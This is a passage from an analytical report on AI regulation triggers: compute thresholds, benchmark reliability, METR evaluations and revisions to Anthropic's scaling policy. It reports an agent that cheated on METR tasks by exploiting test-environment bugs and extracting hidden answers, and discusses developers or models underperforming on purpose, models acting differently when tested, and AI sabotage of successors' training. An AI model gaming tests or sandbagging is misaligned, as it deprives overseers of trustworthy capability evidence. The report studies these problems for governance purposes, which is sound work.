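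Low-precision training raises a similar problem. Some newer designs replace most multiplications with much simpler operations, and Erben and colleagues calculate from the energy saved that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with the same training data, the total would drop from 3.8 × 10^25, almost four times the EU's threshold, to about 10^24, a tenth of it.

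The proposal departs most plainly from the Act on synthetic data. Recital 111 counts the compute used to generate such data, but the proposal would exclude it when the data could also be used to train other models, mostly for practical reasons. A developer might generate ten candidate answers and keep the best, or generate a hundred and keep one, so the same training example can take ten times as much compute in one pipeline as in another. One public data set, UltraFeedback, contains answers from 17 different models, many of them closed products whose makers never disclosed their compute, so an auditor could not reconstruct the total. The exclusion is workable, but it leaves out one of the least compute-intensive ways to pass capability from a large model to a small one.

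Another of their rules would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of total compute, unless the regulator asked for it. This is sensible for measuring compute, since the estimates are no more accurate than that. But DeepSeek's reasoning training, the stage that most improved R1, used about 20 per cent, so a version that used slightly less would not be routinely reported. The regulator's power to ask for more detail would help only if it already suspected that something important had happened in that stage.

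Each rule also changes developers' behaviour. If they must add up the compute of merged models, they have a reason to avoid merging, even where it is good engineering, and any exemption gives them a reason to move work into the exempt category. Erben and colleagues expect regulators to have to revisit the definition frequently as a result. Frequent revision makes planning harder, since a company might design a model around the existing definition and find it changed before release.

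### The case for raising the EU's threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues give reasons both to lower and to raise the European threshold. Gains in algorithmic efficiency are a reason to lower it, and society's adaptation to new capabilities is a reason to raise it. The regulator's limited capacity is another reason to raise it, because each assessment takes expert staff, and an office that has to examine hundreds of models will examine all of them poorly.

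The paper recommends raising the threshold to 10^26, arguing that a threshold of 10^25 would cover too many models, including previous-generation systems that "likely do not pose systemic risks". It proposes using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and considers it increasingly difficult to track a fixed level of capability as efficiency improves. Given that aim, the regulator can judge the threshold by how many models exceed it, and efficiency gains do not require lowering it. The paper treats lowering the threshold as a last resort, since a lower value would bring in many older models along with the few efficient new ones. The Commission could instead designate a dangerous small model individually.

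The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which gives some support to raising the compute threshold. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 can stop qualifying without becoming any less capable. It may be no less dangerous either, and Erben and colleagues say only that such models "likely" do not pose systemic risks. If criminals could misuse GPT-4's level of ability in 2023, they can misuse it now, unless defences have improved. The argument for raising the threshold therefore depends partly on how well society has adapted, which nobody has measured.

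A threshold of 10^26 would soon become outdated too. If the compute of training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, it would catch up with a tenfold increase in the threshold in about a year and a half. Epoch projects 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, the low end of the target range of 10 to 20, but if that number doubles every year, it would pass 20 about a year later. For this reason, Erben and colleagues pair the threshold with reviews twice a year and also sketch one that would move with the largest known training run. As of October 2026, the threshold in force is still 10^25.

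They propose to validate the threshold by assessing the models it covers, and to raise it if those models consistently turn out to pose little risk. Such assessments can reveal false positives, but they can't reveal a dangerous model below the threshold, because the procedure wouldn't assess it. The evidence would therefore tend to favour raising the threshold, regardless of the risk from models below it. The raise-only rule in the FRONTIER Act would build the same tendency into American law.

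Erben and colleagues name two developments that would undermine their approach. First, efficiency could improve faster than compute grows, so regulators would have to lower the threshold and then add conditions, such as a model's development date, to exclude old systems. Second, developers could stop making larger base models and instead improve existing ones with post-training that uses little compute. Erben and colleagues say this would invalidate compute-based governance entirely. They saw no sign of this shift when they wrote. GPT-5 is at least a partial sign of it, though the growth in planned training runs is evidence against such a shift.

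### Hooker's critique and the defence

In 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published *On the limitations of compute thresholds as a governance strategy*, which called the thresholds shortsighted. She argued that the relationship between compute and capability was becoming unpredictable, with smaller models often outperforming larger ones, and that a fixed number would soon be obsolete. She wrote that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold had a clear scientific justification, and that the rules did not say how to count modern training methods. As Ansari notes, Hooker also objected that thresholds leave out improvements made when a model is answering.

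Heim and Koessler, who defended compute as a first filter in the same year, also considered it a crude proxy for risk. They disagreed with Hooker less about the facts than about how useful a crude measure is. Hooker thought the relationship between compute and risk was too unstable to support policy, while Heim and Koessler thought it was good enough to decide which models deserve a closer look.

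Later events supported several of Hooker's predictions. DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-5 both showed large gains from methods that add little to total training compute. The EU has not changed its threshold, although its own research service published advice to raise it. In the JRC study's reply to Hooker, which Heim co-wrote, Erben and colleagues agree that smaller models will reach capabilities that once needed more compute, and they report that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They answer the charge that the thresholds are arbitrary with a justification for covering the top models. It is a better reason than any legislature gave, but it came after the thresholds were in law.

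Her claim about small models has held up less well as a general statement. Small models have overtaken older large ones and can match current large ones on narrow tasks, but broad ability still seems to need a large pre-training run. The growth in spending is indirect evidence for this, since developers would have little reason to keep multiplying their training budgets if more compute had stopped improving capability.

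The case for compute thresholds still holds in a narrower form. Training compute can still identify the companies investing the most in AI models before those models exist. It is a less reliable guide than it was to which of their models is the most capable, and it provides almost no assurance about models below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate smaller models individually, but this depends on someone testing a model whose training compute gave no reason to test it.

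## Why benchmark scores and capability evaluations make uncertain triggers

Test results are less stable than a count of training operations because tests become too easy, contain errors, and give results that depend on how testers run them. Testing is still the obvious alternative to training compute, which is only a proxy for what a model can do. Under the AI Act, the Commission may already classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include benchmarks.

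### Tests that become too easy

A benchmark *saturates* when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, so its scores no longer distinguish them. HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks from 2021, was nearly saturated by early 2025, when researchers working for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared 33 models on it and three other benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90 per cent on HumanEval, and its newer o3-mini scored 97 per cent. On a set of hard mathematics problems, they scored 48 and 95 per cent. The two tests measure different skills, but only the mathematics problems left room to show a large improvement.

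If a legislator had set a trigger at 90 per cent on HumanEval, GPT-4o would have crossed it, and a much more capable successor could score at most ten points more. Raising the trigger to 99 per cent wouldn't help, because there is almost no room left on the scale. A legislator who switched to a harder test would have to decide which score on it matched the old trigger. For example, MMLU-Pro, the successor to the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, offers ten possible answers to each question instead of four, so blind guessing earns about 10 per cent instead of 25.

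### Faulty and leaked questions

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, asks a model to fix a reported bug in an open-source program, then checks the fix with tests the model cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that the engineers judged sound. Developers came to report scores on it routinely when they released a model.

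In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of these had material faults. Most often, the hidden tests required something the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected repairs that worked. The audit covered only problems that models tended to fail, so this rate cannot be extended to the other 362. Even so, the roughly 82 faulty problems make up 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could pass those legitimately, a fair score could not exceed about 84 per cent, and the best reported score was already 80.9 per cent.

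The auditors also found that answers had leaked. The problems come from public code, which many developers use as training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about what they remembered of each problem. Each model reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. Faulty tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it, but nobody knows by how much for a given model, so nobody can correct the score.

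OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, moved its public dashboard to the same test. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the test as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. Frontier models' pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI retracted its recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 of them, and a separate review by human engineers, five to a task, confirmed 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the whole set is broken. The true share could be higher, because neither review looked at tasks the filter had not flagged. If 30 per cent is right, a model that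 passes 80.3 per cent of the tasks must have passed broken ones amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete repairs. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

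OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral auditor, though it published its counts and withdrew its own advice. It says that it uses such results in deployment decisions under its safety policy, and that a flawed evaluation can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. A law that had adopted SWE-bench Verified as its measure in 2025 would have needed a new test in February 2026 and another in July.

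### Tasks that are too short

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures how long a task an agent can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, records how long their successful attempts take, and gives the agent six tries at each task. METR then fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50 per cent *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human, and the agent usually finishes much faster.

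METR can estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half well only if its suite has tasks both shorter and longer than that. In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A model that solves most of those 31 leaves few failures to estimate from, so the result depends on extending the curve of success rate against task length into a range with almost no tasks. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite.

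Near that ceiling, small decisions by the analysts matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its statistical model, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent but changed those of earlier models less. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that time horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Those for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. A rule that set a trigger at "16 hours" would have to name the kind of task, because a model could be far above the line in one field and far below it in another.

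METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three values for the same model. The agent often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. The time horizon then depended on how the analysts scored those runs:

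| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval corresponds to more than five years of full-time work. Each treatment has some justification. Cheating doesn't show whether an agent can do the task, and finding a hole in the test environment is itself a skill that worries regulators. If a law had set a trigger at 40 hours, a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it under the first treatment and above it under the other two.

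METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model did not meet the highest threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR's confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI's approval of the post. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, and it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

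### Why a score is a lower bound

An agent that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do the task, but if it fails, we know only that it failed with the instructions, tools and amount of computing it was given. The same model might succeed if someone reworded the request or let it work for longer. A score obtained without cheating is therefore a lower bound on capability, and how much more the model could do with better support is unknown.

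Evaluators call closing this gap *elicitation*. METR first tries a model on a small practice set to choose a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it. Afterwards, it checks whether the model was allowed enough text to finish. The process usually takes one to two weeks. METR suspects that the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

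The dependence of scores on effort matters most when a low score benefits the developer legally. A developer has good reason to elicit strong performance from a coding model it wants to advertise, but a reason to stop early if passing a test of dangerous skills would trigger duties. An outsider who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model lacks those skills or the developer made too little effort to elicit them. A regulator would need to specify the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts, and revise them as better methods appear.

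Leaked answers, lax tests and undetected cheating produce successes that don't reflect a model's capability, so a score that includes them is not a reliable lower bound on that capability. The same score can therefore be too high for one reason and too low for another.

### What ten attempts can prove

Even a sound test with good elicitation gives only a sample of the model's behaviour. A model often succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails on the next, so testers estimate its success rate from repeated runs, which are expensive for long tasks.

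Suppose a model succeeds in 3 runs out of 10. The best single estimate of its true success rate is 30 per cent, but the exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the model might nearly always fail or usually succeed. A model with a true rate of 7 per cent would produce three or more successes in about one 10-run test out of 40, and a model with a true rate of 65 per cent would produce three or fewer about as often.

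Ten failures in a row look more conclusive than they are. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest rate that the test cannot exclude at the usual standard:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failures | Highest true success rate not excluded (one-sided 95 per cent bound) |
|---|---|
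| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A model with a 26 per cent success rate has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A person with bad intentions can usually try again, so even if a model fails all ten runs of a test, a patient user might still be almost certain to get what they want.

The uncertainty becomes a legal problem when a rule uses the count to decide pass or fail. If a rule required stricter safeguards for any model that succeeded in at least 3 of 10 runs, a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would trigger them in about 32 per cent of tests. A model with a true rate of 40 per cent would avoid them in about 17 per cent. If its developer could run the test three times and report the most favourable result, the second model's chance of avoiding them would rise to about 42 per cent. With 100 runs and a threshold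 of 30 successes, both kinds of error would fall to between 1 and 2 per cent for a single test.

A regulator could put the burden of proof on the developer by requiring a rule-out test, where the upper bound on the model's success rate must lie below the threshold. With a threshold of 30 per cent and ten runs, only a model that failed every time would pass, because a single success raises the upper bound to about 39 per cent. This test is safer, but it would catch many weak models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied stricter safeguards without proof that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic after inconclusive biology tests and OpenAI in its precautionary classifications.

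METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running one task a hundred times would measure the success rate on that task very precisely but reveal almost nothing about the others. The number of different tasks tested therefore limits the evidence for a claim about a whole field, such as "can help with cyberattacks".

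### Checking tests against a real laboratory

Researchers have made the most direct attempt to check tests against outcomes in biology. By early 2026, leading models outperformed experts on written benchmarks about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work.

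The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI tools, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received objectives and equipment but no protocols. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance.

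Four of 77 participants in the AI group (5.2 per cent) achieved that outcome by completing the three core tasks, against five of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, and they got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance and estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

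Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching a technique helped them more than reading about it. The models also often gave wrong answers on the task of choosing DNA fragments, and novices could not easily spot the errors. In that setting, a high score on a written benchmark poorly predicted how much novices would gain. Experts might gain more because they can judge answers and ask better questions, but the trial did not test them.

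The main result is also weak evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to succeed. So few people finished in either group that a doubling of the odds of success would have been statistically significant only about 36 per cent of the time. The forecasters they surveyed also overestimated success, predicting 12 and 27 per cent.

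The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. In most sessions, participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Nearly eight months passed between the first session and publication. Over a period of about that length, frontier models went from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. Tools that connect a model to specialist biology software have appeared since, and users are getting more practised. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

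A larger trial with current models could measure how much they help novices, but it could not show that a model had crossed a threshold until someone decided how much help counts as meaningful. Hong and colleagues note that no consensus exists on this. In the expected-harm formula of Anterola and colleagues, multiplying the chance of success by 1.42 adds 42 per cent to the harm from that route if the number of attempts and the harm per success stay the same. The ends of the interval give a 26 per cent reduction and a 162 per cent increase. These figures are for laboratory exercises, not attacks.

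### Whether any benchmark is ready for legal use

In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published two companions to its study of compute thresholds, both on using benchmarks to classify models under the AI Act. One of them, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), covers tests of harmful behaviour. It proposes two triggers, one for general capability and one for demonstrated harmful tendencies, because a model's danger does not depend on its capability alone. The more expensive safety tests would be run mainly on models that pass an initial capability screen.

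Vanschoren does not claim that usable tests exist for the second trigger. Cybersecurity has fairly mature benchmarks, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One survey he cites lists 144 safety evaluations. Many are narrow, and some use questions written by models, which can be unreliable. Developers use their own frameworks without common standards. He concludes that a simple numerical score will not be enough to establish a model's risk, and he wants human experts to probe models as well.

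The other companion study proposes a way to measure general capability. It takes a basket of public benchmarks and combines the scores into a single number, with weights calculated from the way scores vary together across models. In the worked example, which uses the 33 models mentioned earlier, a regulator would write each score as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiply it by the weight below, add up the four products and subtract 5.25:

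| Benchmark | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |

The regulator would choose a reference model and use its score as the threshold. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the threshold is 0.99. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and would fall just below it, but a gain of about 1.6 percentage points on the science questions alone would have put it above the threshold. The study reports that the ranking remained stable when noise was added or a benchmark removed, but a model near the threshold can still be misclassified even when the overall ranking is stable.

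The method fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, but its benchmarks have quickly become outdated. According to the study, models might already have saturated HumanEval. The full set also included a subset of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned within months. The proposal recommends replacing saturated tests and updating the thresholds every six months, but leaves open whether its method is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

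It also exposes a conflict that updates cannot remove. Developers can assess their own models only if the questions are public, but public questions end up in training data. Secret questions avoid this, but then a public authority has to run the tests or supervise them. The study suggests hidden test sets and relies partly on reputation to stop developers from making their models underperform on purpose, since a low score makes a model look bad to customers. That incentive works for mathematics but would be much weaker for a test of how much a model can help with biological weapons, where no customer rewards a high score.

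Other reviewers have found the same lack of foundations. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) reported that no standards existed to ensure the quality of general-purpose AI evaluations, although the AI Act requires such evaluations for the riskiest models. The European Commission (2025) summarised its own researchers' review of about 110 studies on the shortcomings of benchmarks. Erben and colleagues still regard compute as the best available proxy before deployment.

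Benchmarks can still inform a decision about a single model. An official deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold can look at several tests, ask how the developer ran them and discount those with known faults. An automatic trigger doesn't allow for that judgement, and neither companion study identifies a benchmark that could support a legal consequence on its own.

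## Capability thresholds in developer safety policies and their rewriting

Legislators have mostly tied AI duties to compute, but AI companies' own safety policies rely on capability tests, despite the tests' weaknesses. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar documents by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised its policy eight times, mostly because its staff had trouble deciding when a model had crossed a threshold.

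### The if-then structure

For each threshold in these policies, the company makes a conditional promise. If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company will have specified safeguards in place, or stop training or releasing such models until it does. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree in advance on what to do if that happens.

Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped the first version of its policy would put pressure on its own staff, encourage competitors to copy it, and create agreement about risk. To create that agreement, the company would publish the evidence when a model crossed a threshold and urge governments and rivals to act too. This depended on outsiders being able to recognise that a model had crossed a threshold.

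Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered its existing models, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help people build dangerous weapons. Anthropic defined both in detail but left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined" because those levels were meant for models several generations away. It planned to define them later.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the first version also specified comprehensive tests every three months, 1 per cent of compute for elicitation, and a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger level. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below.

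Anthropic removed most of these details in October 2024. Testing every three months had left teams too little time to improve the tests, and the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. Anthropic would now make a case that each model was far enough below each threshold, instead of fixing the tests in advance. It also turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, into a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level first set, did not call for ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Anthropic corrected these provisional numbers faster than a legislature could have, but most of the changes replaced something an outsider could check with the company's own judgement.

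### The biology threshold

In version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons called CBRN-3. A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The baseline was what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. Anthropic conceded in separate notes that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of worrying capabilities instead.

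The burden of proof lay with Anthropic, which had to argue that each notably more capable model was well below the threshold. First, staff had to identify the most likely routes to harm, test the model without its safety training, and forecast how much its results might improve before the next round of tests. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, found the argument insufficient, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. In a note to this rule, Anthropic anticipated a "substantial period" in which a model could not be shown to be close to a threshold but the company would still be unable to rule out the risk.

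In 2025, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the biological risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. In May the company switched on ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

As safeguards, Anthropic built *classifiers*, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers and block material that could help with such weapons. It also strengthened the protection of its model weights against criminals and other non-state thieves. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the work, believes that without something like the policy Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get round a model's safety rules. The work needed many teams that had other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate.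 Karnofsky has a stake in the matter, and he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers.

Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded sophisticated insiders from the people ASL-3 security had to stop. These are employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from novices comes mainly from large numbers of people using a jailbroken public model, and that the few employees able to steal the model add little to it. The argument is reasonable for this threat, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just when Anthropic needed to meet it.

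The threshold had triggered safeguards without anyone establishing whether a model had crossed it. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, the same kind of study that Hong and colleagues ran, but in February 2026 it still described the results as ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic could accept the doubt at this threshold because it could put ASL-3 in place alone and at reasonable cost. The next weapons threshold, CBRN-4, covered models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. For these models, version 2.2 called for ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic promised to describe in a future update.

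### What version 3.0 kept, dropped and added

Anthropic never published that description. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, saying it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that a single company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels. The research organisation RAND had judged the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance would be easy, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

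Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The plans include keeping ASL-3 protections. The recommendations are more demanding. For example, developers of models that could help design novel weapons should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security against state-level thieves, and it no longer promises to reach that standard alone.

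| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices with known weapons | ASL-3 required | Company plan: keep ASL-3 or better | As in 3.0 |
| Helping experts with novel weapons | ASL-4 expected, but undefined | Company plan: at least ASL-3, for more uses. Industry recommendation: state-level security | Same safeguards, new definition of the threshold |
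| Automating AI research | Two thresholds: replacing an entry-level researcher, and two years' progress in one | One threshold: two years' progress in one | Replacing all research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress |
| If safeguards are missing | Interim measures, or withdraw the model and pause training | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations | As in 3.0, but Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in others |

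The largest loss was the commitment to pause. Anthropic had described the old policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay if it is clearly ahead with a model that can dramatically speed up research and cannot yet show that the risk is contained. It would also delay if every competitor with such a model had strong safeguards and Anthropic's were weaker. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them, and now starts with lighter ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

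Version 3.0 also removed radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyber operations from the policy without explaining why. It added the risk that an AI system used widely inside a company could sabotage the training or testing of its successors.

Two new kinds of document partly make up for the pause. *Risk Reports*, due every three to six months, cover the company's public models and some internal ones, and must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets dated goals that Anthropic calls public targets, not hard commitments. One goal was to build a system that finds jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. A dated goal is easier to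 check than an undefined ASL-4, although in this case Anthropic both chose the test and judged the result.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four more revisions that Anthropic made by July. In April, Anthropic made clear that it might pause outside the situations the policy lists. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

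In May it rewrote the novel-weapons threshold. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" expert teams, while the new one covers models that can replace a specialist of whom only hundreds exist worldwide. The new version is more specific about the required capability, but a model might help a great deal before it could replace such a specialist.

### Karnofsky's defence and the objections

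Karnofsky helped METR devise this kind of policy in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0. He defends the change on its merits. He argues that the old rules distorted Anthropic's assessment of its own models, because everyone involved had a reason to find that a model had not reached one of the higher thresholds, which would have obliged the company to pause or slow down. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure.

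He also thinks public goals motivate a company only when they are achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks was difficult but possible. Protecting model weights from the strongest states would, in his view, have meant something close to a standstill, perhaps for years. Staff preparing for ASL-4 therefore had to choose between projects unlikely to succeed and small improvements, and had no urgent goal.

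Karnofsky argues that a unilateral pause would have achieved little. A very long time may pass between a company failing to prove that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous. A company that paused during that time would look alarmist while its rivals carried on. He accepts that a pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he does not trust anyone to specify them in advance. He thinks people were wrong to believe that Anthropic had bound itself, since it could always revise the policy, but he holds the company responsible for that impression.

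The old policy did contain an exception, which Williams and Freund trace to a 2023 clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to cases where any competitor was passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards. In version 2.2 the exception appeared in a footnote, while the executive summary began with the commitment not to train or deploy. Many readers took the pause to be binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

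They first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to prefer it to the alternatives, which were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the promise on paper and then invoke the footnote. The second option would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its models added. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adopting Risk Reports or Roadmaps. They point out that Anthropic must commission an outside review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and the company judges its redactions to be significant. They suggest that Anthropic could easily have promised minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals.

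Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed version 3.0 among the reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety, because it abandons unilateral promises to slow down or stop when the company cannot give assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in the newsletter thezvi, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin with a list of costly decisions, including the company's biological filtering and the delay of a model called Mythos. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will accept costs for safety, but they do not replace a rule requiring it to do so under set conditions.

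A more specific objection is that uncertainty about measurement cannot by itself justify dropping the pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic already had to act in ambiguous cases as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did so in May 2025 and added safeguards as a result. The case for dropping the pause depends instead on the claims that one company could not build the next safeguards alone and that its rivals would not wait. Both claims would apply equally if Anthropic could measure the threshold perfectly.

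Ambiguity affects when a pause would come. Under a rule-out test, a company has to stop when it can no longer prove that a model is safe, possibly years before any model is dangerous. That early warning is an advantage if the company can put the required safeguards in place. Otherwise, it has to choose between a long halt and interpreting its own evidence leniently. Karnofsky's account of pressure inside Anthropic suggests that lenient interpretation was a real danger, though the account can also be read as a reason to let outsiders judge the evidence.

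### The AI research threshold

If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should find it easier to admit crossing a threshold once the consequences are lighter. The threshold for automated AI research soon provided a test. It covers AI systems that speed up AI development, because every other danger might then arrive sooner than expected.

Version 2.2 gave this threshold a number. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms had been worth a further 2.8-fold, and improvements after training another threefold:

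4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Together these made up a 35-fold yearly gain in *effective compute*, which counts better methods as if they were extra hardware. Two years of progress in one year would then be a gain of 35², or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The last factor, algorithmic progress, was an informal estimate, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave a range of 1.8 to 5.3 for it. If the other two factors stay the same, the threshold could be anywhere from about 500 to 4,500 across that range.

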